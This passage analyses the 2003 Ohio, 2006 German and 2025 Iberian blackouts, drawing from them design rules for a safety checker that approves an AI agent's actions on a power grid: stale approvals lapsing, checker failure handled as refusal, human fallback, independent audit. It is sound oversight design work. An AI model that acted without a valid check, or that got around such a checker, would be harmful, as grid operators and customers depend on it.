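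At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and new data piled up behind the event it was processing. At 14:41 the server that hosted it failed. A backup server took over all the programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The start-up diagnostics showed every process running, so the staff thought they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in, and the operators had not realised that the alarms had stopped.

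The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 and again at 15:19 about a brief trip on Star-South Canton, a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. NERC points out that on a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have been printed in the hour and a half that passed before anyone became suspicious. While the servers were down, many of the control room's paper charts also drew a straight line, because the pens stayed at the last value they had received.

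The automatic mode of FirstEnergy's own contingency analysis program had given trouble since the company installed the system in 1995, so staff ran the analysis by hand when they had doubts about the state of the grid. On 14 August, those doubts came too late. The Task Force says that FirstEnergy performed no contingency analysis after losing either Eastlake 5 or Harding-Chamberlin, though a note in the same report describes the program as "likely running but not consulted". Investigators could not determine whether the program's data were up to date.

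### Telling a pass from a missing check

The checker can fail, just as a line or a generator can, but its failure is harder to see. A line failure changes the meter readings, whereas FirstEnergy's alarm failure left operators seeing what they would have seen if nothing had gone wrong on the grid. The failure of MISO's state estimator was easier to notice because it did not produce a solution, and people then began repairing it.

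A checker that approves an AI agent's actions therefore needs three possible answers: pass, violation, or no valid check. The agent must treat "no valid check" as a refusal. A pass should include the time of the measurements, the version of the grid model, and the number of listed contingencies the software solved. Otherwise, an empty list of violations could mean that the software solved all 800 cases or that it solved none.

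Submitting a known unsafe action every few minutes, to see whether the checker refuses it, is a better test than only confirming that the checker is running. FirstEnergy's diagnostics confirmed that its alarm program was running when it was in fact frozen. The better test would have exposed the frozen alarms, but not MISO's wrong line statuses. To catch those, the checker has to compare its model with fresh measurements and withhold approval when they disagree. A backup checker also has to start from a clean state, or it may inherit the fault that stopped the first one.

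Refusing every action is not always safe, however. After 15:05, someone had to act to secure the Ohio grid. If an AI agent had been in charge and had lost its permission to act because the checker was down, the grid would have stayed insecure. When the checker fails, the system must therefore alert a human operator and activate a simple, tested fallback control that does not depend on the failed software.

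### Lines that failed below their ratings

Harding-Chamberlin was the first of three 345-kilovolt lines that FirstEnergy lost to trees within 36 minutes.

| Line | Final trip | Load as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% |
| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% |

None of these lines exceeded its rated load. Lines sag when they are hot, but the Task Force concluded that the cause was the height of the trees, which FirstEnergy had allowed to grow into space that should have been clear. That afternoon, Harding-Chamberlin could carry less than half the load that the contingency analysis would have assumed. Contingency analysis compares flows with limits but does not check whether those limits are correct, so the finding that the grid was secure at 15:05 holds only if every line could carry its rated load.

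The trees also undermined the assumption that a second failure is unlikely to follow soon after the first. NERC calls the three trips "non-random, common mode failures" and considers it extremely unlikely that three such lines would trip independently within about half an hour.

Even without trees, the ratings were doubtful. FirstEnergy based many of its emergency ratings on a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second, but after 15:00 the wind in parts of the Akron area was between zero and 0.6 metres per second. Companies also used different ratings for the same line. FirstEnergy rated its Sammis-Star line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit that combines real and reactive power), while MISO, PJM and AEP used an emergency rating of 1,076 MVA. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have been 8% below FirstEnergy's limit and 12% above the limit the others used.

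The voltage limits had a similar weakness. FirstEnergy accepted voltages as low as 90% of the nominal value, when most of its neighbours required 95%. According to the investigators' simulations, if the Perry plant had tripped before 15:05, voltages at key points would have fallen to about 93%. That met FirstEnergy's standard, but the voltage might have collapsed if demand had then risen by 150 MW, about 2% of the area's load.

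An approval rule for an AI agent has to treat its limits as data that can be wrong. It should record where each limit came from and when someone last compared it with the equipment. It could also adjust limits after events in the field. The Star-South Canton line had already tripped at 14:27, when it touched a tree at less than 55% of its emergency rating, and then reconnected automatically. A cautious checker would have lowered the line's limit to the load at which it tripped until someone had inspected the line.

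### The last chance

After the Star-South Canton line tripped, its power moved to the 138-kilovolt lines around Akron and to Sammis-Star, the remaining 345-kilovolt path from eastern Ohio. The 138-kilovolt lines began to sag and trip too. AEP had asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power trades across the region, but this would have done little, because about 96% of the flow on Sammis-Star served FirstEnergy's own customers and transactions. The area had no spare generation left. The only effective remedy was to disconnect customers in and around Cleveland and Akron.

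The investigators calculated that this would have required cutting at least 1,500 MW of load, more than a fifth of the area's demand. The cut would have reduced the load on the Sammis-Star line from 120% of its rating to 101% and raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8% to 95.9%. The Task Force is not quite consistent about how long operators had to make the cut. It warns in one place that by 15:46 it may already have been too late, but concludes in another that the same cut could have averted the blackout at any time before Sammis-Star tripped at 16:05:57.

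FirstEnergy did not try to disconnect customers. It had no automatic scheme for doing so and could switch off only some of them by remote control. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company never declared an emergency. Once the Sammis-Star line had tripped, operators could no longer stop the cascade. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

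### Was the rule sound?

One could read this case as a failure of compliance alone. NERC found seven violations of its policies, including FirstEnergy's failure to use its analysis tools and to return to a secure state within 30 minutes. If FirstEnergy had run the test after 15:05 and acted on the result, it could probably have prevented the cascade. The investigators simulated disconnecting 500 MW, and then 1,000 MW, before Star-South Canton's final trip. They found that this would have kept Sammis-Star in service, though they doubted it would have saved Star-South Canton, because of the tree under that line.

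But even an operator who noticed the loss of Harding-Chamberlin at once could have followed the rule and still lost a second line while the grid was insecure. The rule allowed 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, and Hanna-Juniper tripped after 26.

FirstEnergy also contributed to the blackout in ways that broke no clear rule. NERC had no standard for tree clearance or line ratings, and no detailed requirements for testing control-room software. FirstEnergy cleared vegetation from its lines every five years, and a study for the investigation judged its practices normal for the industry. The voltage standards were vague enough for the company to read them as permitting its low limits. The N-1 criterion was a sound test of the loss of one line, but it depended on limits, data and software that no equally strict rule covered.

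The existing rules were voluntary. A utility that failed an audit did not have to correct the problem, and the regional councils withheld details of who had violated which standard from NERC as confidential. The council responsible for FirstEnergy also had close financial ties to the company, and matched its own employees' retirement savings with FirstEnergy shares. The Task Force found no evidence of favouritism, but recommended funding NERC and the councils in a way that made them independent of the companies they oversaw. Whoever audits the checker of an AI agent should be just as independent of the agent's developer and operator.

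The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. According to Bhatt and Myrda's *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*, NERC took on the new role of Electric Reliability Organization in July 2006, and compliance became enforceable in June 2007. NERC has since written a standard that covers alarm software that freezes unnoticed, as FirstEnergy's did. The standard, IRO-018-1(i), requires every reliability coordinator to have a monitor that notifies the operators when the alarm software has failed.

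## Germany, November 2006: an outdated approval and an unchecked action

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German system operator E.ON Netz switched off a power line so that a cruise ship could pass under it. Half an hour later, the grid of continental Europe split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. In Ohio, the software that should have revealed the danger had stalled or was not running. E.ON Netz's software worked, but its staff twice relied on their own judgement instead of using it.

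### An approval for another night

The Meyerwerft shipyard sends new cruise ships down the river Ems to the North Sea. The largest cannot safely pass under the double-circuit 380-kilovolt line from Conneforde to Diele while it is live. In September the shipyard asked E.ON Netz to switch the line off at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON Netz analysed the case with standard planning data, found no violation of the N-1 criterion, and gave provisional approval on 27 October. Two neighbouring operators, RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, tested their own grids and found they would be heavily loaded but secure. TenneT and E.ON Netz also agreed to allow 350 MW less cross-border trade that night.

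At about noon on 3 November, the shipyard asked to bring the switching forward by three hours, to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz agreed because it expected higher demand and less wind power at that hour, and so less power flowing west. Accounts of how it checked this differ. UCTE writes in one place that a new analysis showed no violation, and in another that E.ON Netz made only an empirical estimate. According to the German energy regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem am 4. November 2006* (2007), E.ON Netz ran neither an N-1 calculation nor a simulation.

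E.ON Netz did not tell its neighbours about the new time. The forecast file it sent to all UCTE operators that evening still showed the line in service. On 4 November, TenneT cut import capacity by a further 159 MW, but for the early hours of the 5th. TenneT learned of the change only at about 19:00. By then, nobody could reduce the trades, because the auction rules guaranteed the capacity from 08:00 on the previous day except in an emergency. That deadline had passed when the shipyard called, so prompt notice would not have made the reduction possible. But it would have given the neighbours 31 more hours to test the new plan or object to it.

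The approval of 27 October was therefore based on less trade across the Dutch border than there was at 22:00 on 4 November. An approval for an AI agent's action should list the assumptions behind it, such as the time window, the equipment in service and any agreed cap on trade, and should lapse when one of them no longer holds. If someone reschedules the action, the agent has to submit it again.

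E.ON Netz's approval did have a safeguard of this kind, because it was conditional on a fresh analysis immediately before the switching. The company's own rules also required staff to check the N-1 criterion. At 21:29 they calculated what the flows would be with the line out and found no limit exceeded. The cut to 30 MW in the triangle network passed this same ordinary check. Staff did not simulate any contingency with the line out, but assumed from experience that the grid would withstand one. The control system let them open the line without this simulation. With an AI agent, the control system should reject any switching command that the checker has not passed for the present state of the grid.

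E.ON blamed "errors of human assessment", according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself* (2006). But its control room also had a poor tool. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, staff had to start each N-1 calculation by hand, then choose one outage and the other piece of equipment to examine. The other German operators generally ran the analysis automatically, usually every 15 minutes.

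An automatic run might still have come too late. E.ON Netz finished opening the line at 21:39, so a 15-minute cycle would have revealed the problem by 21:54 at the latest. That was 16 minutes before the cascade, and changing the output of power stations under E.ON Netz's contract took at least 15. *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, therefore calls for a set procedure for calculations before and after every planned line opening, in addition to the regular ones.

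### One line with two limits

When the line went out of service, its power moved to lines further south. The flow on the line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which connects E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's, rose by more than 600 MW. UCTE's investigators later simulated the grid at 21:40 and found that it no longer met the N-1 criterion. If either the Bechterdissen-Elsen or the Elsen-Twistetal line had failed, the current from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf would have exceeded 2,100 amperes (A), and that line would have tripped at once. E.ON Netz's control room had just received overload warnings for both the Bechterdissen-Elsen and Elsen-Twistetal lines.

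Each end of the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line had its own protective relay, with its own settings.

| | Landesbergen end (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf end (RWE) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal capacity of the line | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Warning | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A, for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay trips the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

Either relay can disconnect the line, so the lower setting is the limit. E.ON Netz allowed its staff to exceed an alarm threshold by up to 25% for a short time while they applied a remedy, which for this line meant up to 2,500 A. If a failure had pushed the current to 2,200 A, that rule would have given staff time for corrective action, but the relay at Wehrendorf, set to 2,100 A, would have disconnected the line before they could act.

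E.ON Netz said its staff did not know the Wehrendorf settings. RWE said it had last sent them in September 2003. RWE's control room mentioned its limits again by telephone at 21:41, when the line was carrying about 1,780 A.

This line might therefore have passed an N-1 calculation that used E.ON Netz's own figures. The grid would still have failed the calculation, because on another east-west route the loss of one circuit would have overloaded the other, in some cases by more than 25%. A checker should take the trip settings from both ends of every line and refuse approval if any are missing.

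E.ON Netz had switched the line off for ships 14 times since 1995, but that experience was also a poor guide to 4 November, because construction work had split the substation at Borken in two and blocked one of the routes from east to west. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* includes a simulation with Borken in its usual layout. In that simulation, the flow from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf was 13% lower, and neither of the two dangerous outages would have pushed it past the alarm threshold. An AI agent trained on earlier ship passages could have learned that switching the line off was safe.

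For a few minutes, E.ON Netz could easily have undone the switching. At 21:42 it told the shipyard that the line was dead and the ship could go. ERGEG believes there was still time to reconnect the line after the warnings, but after that message to the shipyard, E.ON Netz would first have had to make sure the ship was clear. When other people will rely on an AI agent's action, the checker should test the grid again after the action and before anyone tells them to go ahead.

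### Three operators, three separate checks

RWE did run the N-1 analysis, both just before and just after the switching, and its grid passed. The analysis left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid, and UCTE rules did not specify how far beyond its own grid an operator had to check. The omitted failures included the two outages that an RWE relay made dangerous. RWE knew the relay's setting but did not test those outages. E.ON Netz could have tested them, but its staff did not have the setting in mind. TenneT also reported that its grid would be secure, and at about 21:30 both neighbours agreed to the switching.

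Bialek's *Why has it happened again* compares the 2006 blackout with those of 2003. He argues that in both years each utility looked after its own area and nobody saw the whole system.

Separate approvals from each affected operator are therefore not enough for an AI agent. One checker has to combine the outages on one side of the border with the limits on the other. European operators must now include influential failures in neighbouring grids on their contingency lists, which partly meets this requirement. They also need each other's current relay settings and a way to tell the checker immediately when a planned outage is rescheduled.

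### The switching at Landesbergen

Between 22:02 and 22:10 the flow from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf rose by about 130 MW. UCTE attributes about 70 MW of this to a shift in the exchange between Germany and the Netherlands, and 30 MW to three power stations that raised their output. Such changes are normal around 22:00, when new trading schedules take effect. So even a correct approval at 21:30 should have expired by 22:00, unless the checker had also simulated the new schedules.

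At 22:07 the current was about 1,900 A, above RWE's warning value, and RWE asked E.ON Netz to act. Changing the output of power stations would have taken too long. German operators also had to try measures without direct cost, such as switching, before measures that cost money. E.ON Netz's staff decided to couple two busbars, the metal bars to which lines connect, in the Landesbergen substation. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 A. They closed the switch at 22:10:11 without simulating the change or consulting RWE.

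In UCTE's later simulation, the coupling raised the current by 67 A. At 22:10:13 the relay at Wehrendorf disconnected the line, at 2,120 A.

The staff had relied on a rule of thumb that a more closely meshed grid spreads power more evenly, but this rule can fail. Suppose 180 MW flows from east to west through a substation with two separate busbars, A and B. The line from the east to A has a reactance of 2, and the line from A to the west has a reactance of 1. For B, the values are 1 and 2. Each route has a total reactance of 3, so each carries 90 MW. Coupling the busbars lets the power divide again inside the substation, and more of it takes the westward line with the lower reactance. The line from A then carries 120 MW and the line from B only 60 MW. Coupling would therefore relieve an overload on the line from B but worsen one on the line from A.

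The coupling was probably not the whole cause of the trip. The simulated increase of 67 A accounts for less than a third of the rise from 1,900 to 2,120 A. Either the flow was still growing for other reasons, or the simulation, which used data from 22:00, understated the effect. Because the grid was already insecure, UCTE does not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance. That is a fair judgement about responsibility, but a checker would still have had good reason to refuse the coupling.

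Other lines tripped in quick succession, and by 22:10:28 the grid was splitting into three. The western part, from Portugal to western Germany, lost almost 9,000 MW of imports, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz within eight seconds. Emergency systems, with a little manual help from operators, disconnected about 17,000 MW of demand. This was almost twice the lost imports because generators with a combined output of 10,900 MW, many of them wind farms, also shut down. The north-eastern part had too much power, and its frequency rose to 51.4 hertz. Operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions in less than two hours. "We weren't very far from a European blackout," said Pierre Bornard, a director of the French operator RTE, according to DW.

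### When there is no time to check

UCTE attributes the missing consultation with RWE to the "necessary rush". E.ON Netz's staff had about three minutes between the warning and the switching, which is little time for a person who has to start each calculation by hand but a long time for a computer. The conventional AC solver that Titz and colleagues timed needs about 15 milliseconds for one power flow on a large test grid, and under a minute for all the single outages. Computers were slower in 2006, but a single power flow would have shown that the coupling would raise the current, and the same control room had run one on live data at 21:29.

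In such an emergency, the checker can simulate the grid with and without the proposed action, and approve the action if it reduces the worst violation without causing a new one. It should not require a full pass of the N-1 test. The grid already fails that test, and a strict requirement would block most remedies because they improve the grid without making it secure at once. The coupling at Landesbergen would have failed the comparison between acting and not acting.

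If there is no time even for that, the agent should use only actions that the checker has tested in advance. UCTE recommended that operators prepare remedial actions and regularly test them by simulation. A checker could do this in the background, store the actions that would relieve each heavily loaded line, and discard them when the grid changes.

Changes in generation or trade are easier to prepare than switching, because they leave the distribution factors unchanged. By UCTE's figures, an extra 340 MW of exchange from Germany to the Netherlands added about 70 MW to the flow on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line. To reduce that flow by the 50 MW that E.ON Netz's staff hoped for, operators would have had to cut the exchange by roughly 240 MW, starting by 21:55. After that, the remaining quick option was to disconnect customers, which German rules allowed when time was too short for anything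 else. Disconnecting a few hundred megawatts would have been a small loss compared with the 17,000 MW that were lost, but it is hard to justify cutting off customers to prevent a cascade that no calculation has predicted.

There is also a case for acting without complete information. After the split, operators tried to reconnect lines with little coordination. Several attempts failed within seconds, and one also tripped two transformers. UCTE nevertheless defends this approach, because coordinating would have taken longer and the overloaded north-eastern part might have split again in the meantime. These attempts had a protection that the coupling at Landesbergen lacked. E.ON Netz's devices closed a line only if the two sides differed by no more than 0.5 hertz in frequency, 15 kilovolts in voltage and 10 degrees in phase angle. They could measure these differences on the spot, without a model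 of the European grid.

An AI agent could have similar permission to reconnect equipment in an emergency, as long as a device that it cannot override makes the final measurement. If it has no such device, no prepared action and no time for a simulation, it should hand over to a human operator and the fallback control rather than act on a guess.

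## Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a collapse the rule did not foresee

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Spain had been using 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, and the Spanish grid was not fully back until 04:00 the next morning, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage that was too high.

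The Iberian grid had passed the N-1 test, which nobody ran in time in Ohio and which the staff skipped in Germany. Power Peak Digest, citing the panel's earlier factual report, says the regional coordination centre had found no violation of the N-1 criterion. The centre had checked whether planned outages were compatible, whether there was enough generation to meet demand, and whether the region's grids would be secure together. The Spanish system operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), adds that according to the final report, all the analyses met the security criteria. But the centre's checks were part of operational planning and covered the grid that planners expected. By 12:30, half an hour of emergency switching had changed that grid.

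### Reactive power and overvoltage

In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth without doing any work. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). A coil stores energy in its magnetic field and returns it twice in every cycle. A capacitor does the same with its electric field, but at the opposite moments. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. If an area produces more than it absorbs, its voltage rises.

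A power line is both a coil and a capacitor. Its net production is roughly

$$Q = bV^2 - 3xI^2,$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current in each of the three conductors, and $b$ and $x$ describe the line's capacitance and reactance. Suppose a line of about 100 kilometres produces 60 Mvar at 400 kilovolts and absorbs 90 Mvar when it carries 1,000 A. On balance it absorbs 30 Mvar. At 500 A it absorbs only a quarter as much, 22.5 Mvar, so it now produces 37.5 Mvar on balance. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends towards high voltage. If an operator closes a second, identical line next to the first, each carries 500 A and the pair produces 75 Mvar. Closing the line has added 105 Mvar, although it halved the load on the first line and would look like an improvement in any check of overloads. High voltage also feeds itself, because the first term grows with the square of the voltage.

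Equipment on the grid has to absorb the surplus reactive power. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, can do this, but in Spain staff switched almost all of them by hand. Conventional power stations can adjust their absorption continuously, and Spanish rules required this of nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, describes this arrangement as rare for a grid with so much solar and wind power. At a power factor of 0.98, a solar plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it generates. If it halves its output, it also halves its absorption, however high the voltage is. If it disconnects, it absorbs nothing, the voltage rises, and the next plant may disconnect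 too.

### Half an hour of successful actions

At 12:03, power and voltage in Spain began to swing 0.6 times a second. The swings lasted almost five minutes and moved the voltage by up to 30 kilovolts, according to the grid operator's investigation, *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (Red Eléctrica, 2025). They returned at 12:16. At 12:19 a slower swing began, with the Iberian generators moving together against those in the rest of the continent once every five seconds. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) reports that the power exchanged with France swung by 1,480 MW as a result. If such swings grow, generators can fall out of step with each other.

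The operators responded with a protocol that Red Eléctrica shared with its French counterpart, RTE. They also dealt with the low voltage that the swings caused.

| Measure | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect 400-kilovolt lines | Tie the generators together more closely | The lines produce reactive power and take current off their neighbours |
| Cut exports to France and Portugal | Relieve the long path on which power was swinging | Lines carry less, and solar plants that reduce output absorb less |
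| Disconnect shunt reactors | Raise the voltage that the swings had pulled down | The reactors stop absorbing |

According to Rouco's figures, at 09:00 operators had switched off more than a quarter of the 400-kilovolt lines in central and southern Spain, measured by length, to keep the voltage down. Between 12:00 and 12:30 they reconnected 11 lines to stop the swings.

The panel found that the measures damped the oscillations and that the voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range. An AI agent that took the same steps could therefore have passed a check of each step against the voltage limits. Together, however, the steps used up much of the grid's margin. In a simulation of the grid at 12:30, Rouco gradually disconnected renewable plants in the south-west until the voltage rose uncontrollably. At the Carmona substation, this took the loss of 1,268 MW. When the line and reactor switching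 of the previous half hour was reversed, it took 2,964 MW.

This shows why a checker should measure the combined effect of a series of actions against the state before the first one. If it compares each action only with the state just before it, small, acceptable losses of margin can add up to a large one. This does not prove that the operators should have done nothing, since the simulation of high voltage does not show how the swings would have developed if nobody had damped them.

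The operators may also have been treating the wrong kind of oscillation. Red Eléctrica concluded afterwards that a solar plant in Badajoz had forced the 0.6 hertz swings, probably because of a faulty control. EPRI points out that protocols for natural oscillations may not work against forced ones, for which the usual remedy is to find the source and remove it. EPRI also estimates that damping during the swings was close to zero and considers the mitigation relatively ineffective, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's verdict. The swings did stop, but Red Eléctrica itself says that the forced ones disappeared when the plant stabilised. A prediction that an action will help therefore depends on the diagnosis, and the agent should have to state its diagnosis so that the checker can test it against measurements.

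By 12:22 the voltage was rising, and the control room began to reconnect reactors. It also asked for another gas-fired power station in the south, which needed an hour and a half to connect. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff did not have time to switch it on.

### Twenty-seven seconds

In the minute before 12:32:57, exports to France fell quickly and large solar plants reduced their output to follow new schedules. Generators in the local distribution networks were also dropping out, so those networks drew more from the transmission grid, which looked like a 434 MW rise in demand. Red Eléctrica traced about 117 MW of this to a few plants. It attributes the rest to units smaller than 1 MW, including household solar panels, which it could not observe individually.

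At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar generation, which had been absorbing 165 Mvar. At 12:33:16 Badajoz lost 727 MW of generation. About a second later, plants in five provinces disconnected, removing another 928 MW. Every loss raised the voltage further. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:24 the Spanish grid collapsed.

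The three losses came to 2,010 MW. EPRI (2025) noted that reserves were sufficient for the loss of about 2,000 MW, or two nuclear units. But those reserves replace missing active power and do not necessarily absorb reactive power, so a test of reserves alone would have missed the danger.

The emergency systems did not account for rising voltage either. As the frequency fell, automatic devices disconnected pumps and then customers. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it also reduced the load on the lines and pushed the voltage up. Operators had earlier switched the direct-current link with France to a constant export of 1,000 MW to damp the oscillations. This did further harm, because the link kept exporting that amount while the peninsula was running out of power, until it disconnected just before the collapse. If an AI agent is approved to use such a setting, the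 approval should specify the conditions under which the setting ends and require a device that ends it without waiting for the agent.

### What the limits did not show

The loss in Granada was an ordinary contingency, a single transformer with the generation behind it. According to Red Eléctrica, the voltage at the transmission substation rose from below 418 kilovolts before the loss to 424 afterwards, still well under the Spanish limit of 435. The grid had in effect passed a real N-1 test, but 19 seconds after the loss, other plants disconnected.

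A passed test rules out a cascade only if equipment stays connected while the grid is within its limits. In Spain, some equipment disconnected even though the grid was within those limits. As with the relay at Wehrendorf in 2006, the limits in the test differed from the values at which equipment disconnected.

One reason was the transformers between the 400-kilovolt grid and the smaller networks that collect power from solar and wind plants. These transformers have taps, which change the ratio between the two voltages. For example, the taps might be set to give 235 kilovolts on the plant's side when the main grid is at 395. If the main grid rises to 418 kilovolts before the taps move, the plant's side reaches almost 249, above the Spanish limit of 245 for that level, while the main grid is still well within its own limit. EPRI found that the voltage sometimes rose by more than 15 kilovolts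 in 30 seconds, while automatic tap changers typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first step. A grid model that stops at the connection point cannot show this overvoltage.

The plants' protection settings were another reason. In Spain, generators must withstand 440 kilovolts at the connection point for at least an hour. The limit for normal operation is only 5 kilovolts lower, so a relay set to exactly 440 that reads 1.2% too high would trip at about 435, the normal limit. The panel found that many settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Red Eléctrica found plants that had tripped too early, or with too little margin for measurement errors.

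Even with correct settings, the margin was small. Under Portugal's upper limit of 420 kilovolts, which is also the limit in most of Europe, the 424 kilovolts after the loss in Granada would have been a violation, or at best a temporary exception. The grid itself would have been the same, but the operator would have had a reason to act before the loss. A checker therefore needs the distance between each limit and the point at which equipment disconnects, and it should tighten the limit if that distance is smaller than the possible measurement error.

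The exact voltages are somewhat uncertain. Red Eléctrica had no high-speed measurements at the two substations in Badajoz where the next plants tripped, so it relied on slower readings and on measurements from a neighbouring substation. EPRI describes some of the evidence about the early trips as conflicting.

### Generators that did not behave like the model

Planners had relied on conventional power stations to hold the voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations always assumed that every unit met its obligations. On 28 April, several units did not absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, and the panel lists this failure among the causes.

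The assumption credited generators with more voltage control than the rule required. A generator complied if it met the voltage control requirement in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. It could miss three of the 12 samples, so a compliant generator might be of no help for 15 minutes. The panel also found that the rule did not specify how a generator should behave during fast changes, and that generators faced no economic consequence for falling short.

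The shortfall was not new. Enlit reports that the panel found reactive power had repeatedly differed from what operators expected before the blackout. There was another warning on 22 April, when the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and went above 440 kilovolts at some points, and customers connected to the transmission grid were cut off. On the morning of the blackout, transformers supplying the railway tripped at two substations while the transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what may have happened later at other installations.

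Operators could use these events to correct the model. After each action of an AI agent, the checker can compare the predicted voltage with the measured voltage. If a generator repeatedly absorbs less reactive power than the model predicts, the checker should use the measured response instead. It can also test for a generator that stays connected but does not respond, which a list of equipment losses leaves out. Because so few generators were controlling the voltage in southern Spain, that failure might have been more serious than the loss of a line.

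EPRI describes a similar model error behind a blackout in Brazil in 2023. The real-time tools there did not represent wind and solar plants accurately, so the operator did not know how risky the grid's state was. A single 500-kilovolt line tripped, and the resulting cascade cut power to about 30 million people. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of a single line, but testing for it requires an accurate model of the grid.

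### Whether the events exceeded the N-1 criterion

Red Eléctrica argues that the rule was not meant for such a day. Red Eléctrica (2025) said the circumstances had far exceeded the N-1 criterion, and in its investigation it counts up to N-12. In its statement on the final report, the company says the incorrect disconnections alone amounted to at least N-9.

The count of N-12 is open to objection. Its first four steps (the two oscillations, the weak response of conventional generators and the behaviour of the renewable plants) are not losses of equipment. Most of the later steps were not independent, because each loss raised the voltage for the remaining plants. If every loss in a cascade counted as a separate contingency, almost any blackout would seem to exceed what the rule covers, even though the rule is meant to stop the first loss from causing the others.

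Still, the operator could not reasonably test every combination of plants that might wrongly disconnect. According to Red Eléctrica, panel members from outside the company simulated the day with the underperforming conventional units absorbing more reactive power, and the blackout did not happen. That supports the operator's complaint about the generators but weakens the argument from the number of failures. If better voltage control would have prevented the blackout, the grid did not need to be able to withstand nine unrelated losses.

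The power companies mainly blame the operator's planning. A study for their association, AELEC, concludes that the grid was vulnerable because it had too few conventional plants and they were unevenly distributed (summarised in Compass Lexecon's *Analysis of events leading to the peninsular blackout of April 28th*, 2025). According to Strategic Energy, the study also found that reconnecting lines and changing the exchange with France made matters worse. Rouco, whose work Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned, calculates that the margin at Carmona would have been 2,758 MW instead of 1,268 MW if the power stations that ran two days later, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia, had been running on the day of the blackout.

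The government's own investigation supports part of this. In a passage that Rouco quotes, the Comité de Análisis (2025) found that only 11 thermal units were connected at 12:30, fewer than on any other day of the year. It also found that transmission voltages appeared to have stayed within operating limits until then. EPRI, whose review Endesa and Iberdrola also paid for, adds that one of two generators chosen to control voltage in the south-west had become unavailable the night before and that Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. Red Eléctrica replies that the panel does not list its scheduling among the causes.

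In both explanations, too little reactive power was absorbed in the south. The operator says the connected generators should have absorbed more, while the generators say the operator should have connected more of them. The panel names no single cause and leaves liability to the national authorities. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, opened about twenty cases against Red Eléctrica and six energy companies, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC Opens Investigation into Red Eléctrica and Energy Giants for 2025 Blackout*.

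Whoever was at fault, the plan no longer matched the grid once that generator in the south-west dropped out, and an approval based on it should have lapsed, like the one for the rescheduled switching in Germany. EPRI found nothing in the reports it reviewed about which grid layout Red Eléctrica had studied the day before, which lines it expected to reconnect, or how its real-time tools performed. Operators had switched lines, reactors and other equipment by hand more than a hundred times that morning. Contingency analysis often runs only every five or ten minutes, so its results can be out of date when switching is that frequent.

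### Remedies

The panel recommends better voltage control by generators, closer monitoring of oscillations, corrected protection settings, and emergency systems that can handle fast voltage changes. The technology for these measures already exists, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). Spain updated its voltage control procedure in June 2025. Until then, renewable plants had not been allowed to take part in voltage control, as industry associations complained in Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025). The new voltage control service had started by April 2026, according to Red Eléctrica (2026). The regulator, CNMC (2026), has also called for measures against abrupt voltage changes, but maintains that the system had the regulatory tools to guarantee supply at the time of the blackout.

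Rouco shows that operators also now keep more gas-fired units connected in Andalusia. On 5 May 2025 the voltage's fastest change was about 5 kilovolts a minute, compared with 15 to 20 on the days of the earlier disturbances. One quiet day is weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect with more generators controlling the voltage.

Reactors that switch on automatically when the voltage gets too high would help as well. EPRI considers such schemes effective but found few of them in Spain. They don't need a model of the whole grid or an AI agent, and they could have used some of the idle 42% of reactor capacity without waiting for staff. They would need testing too, since a reactor that connects during a brief upward swing may still be on when the voltage falls again, and lower it further.

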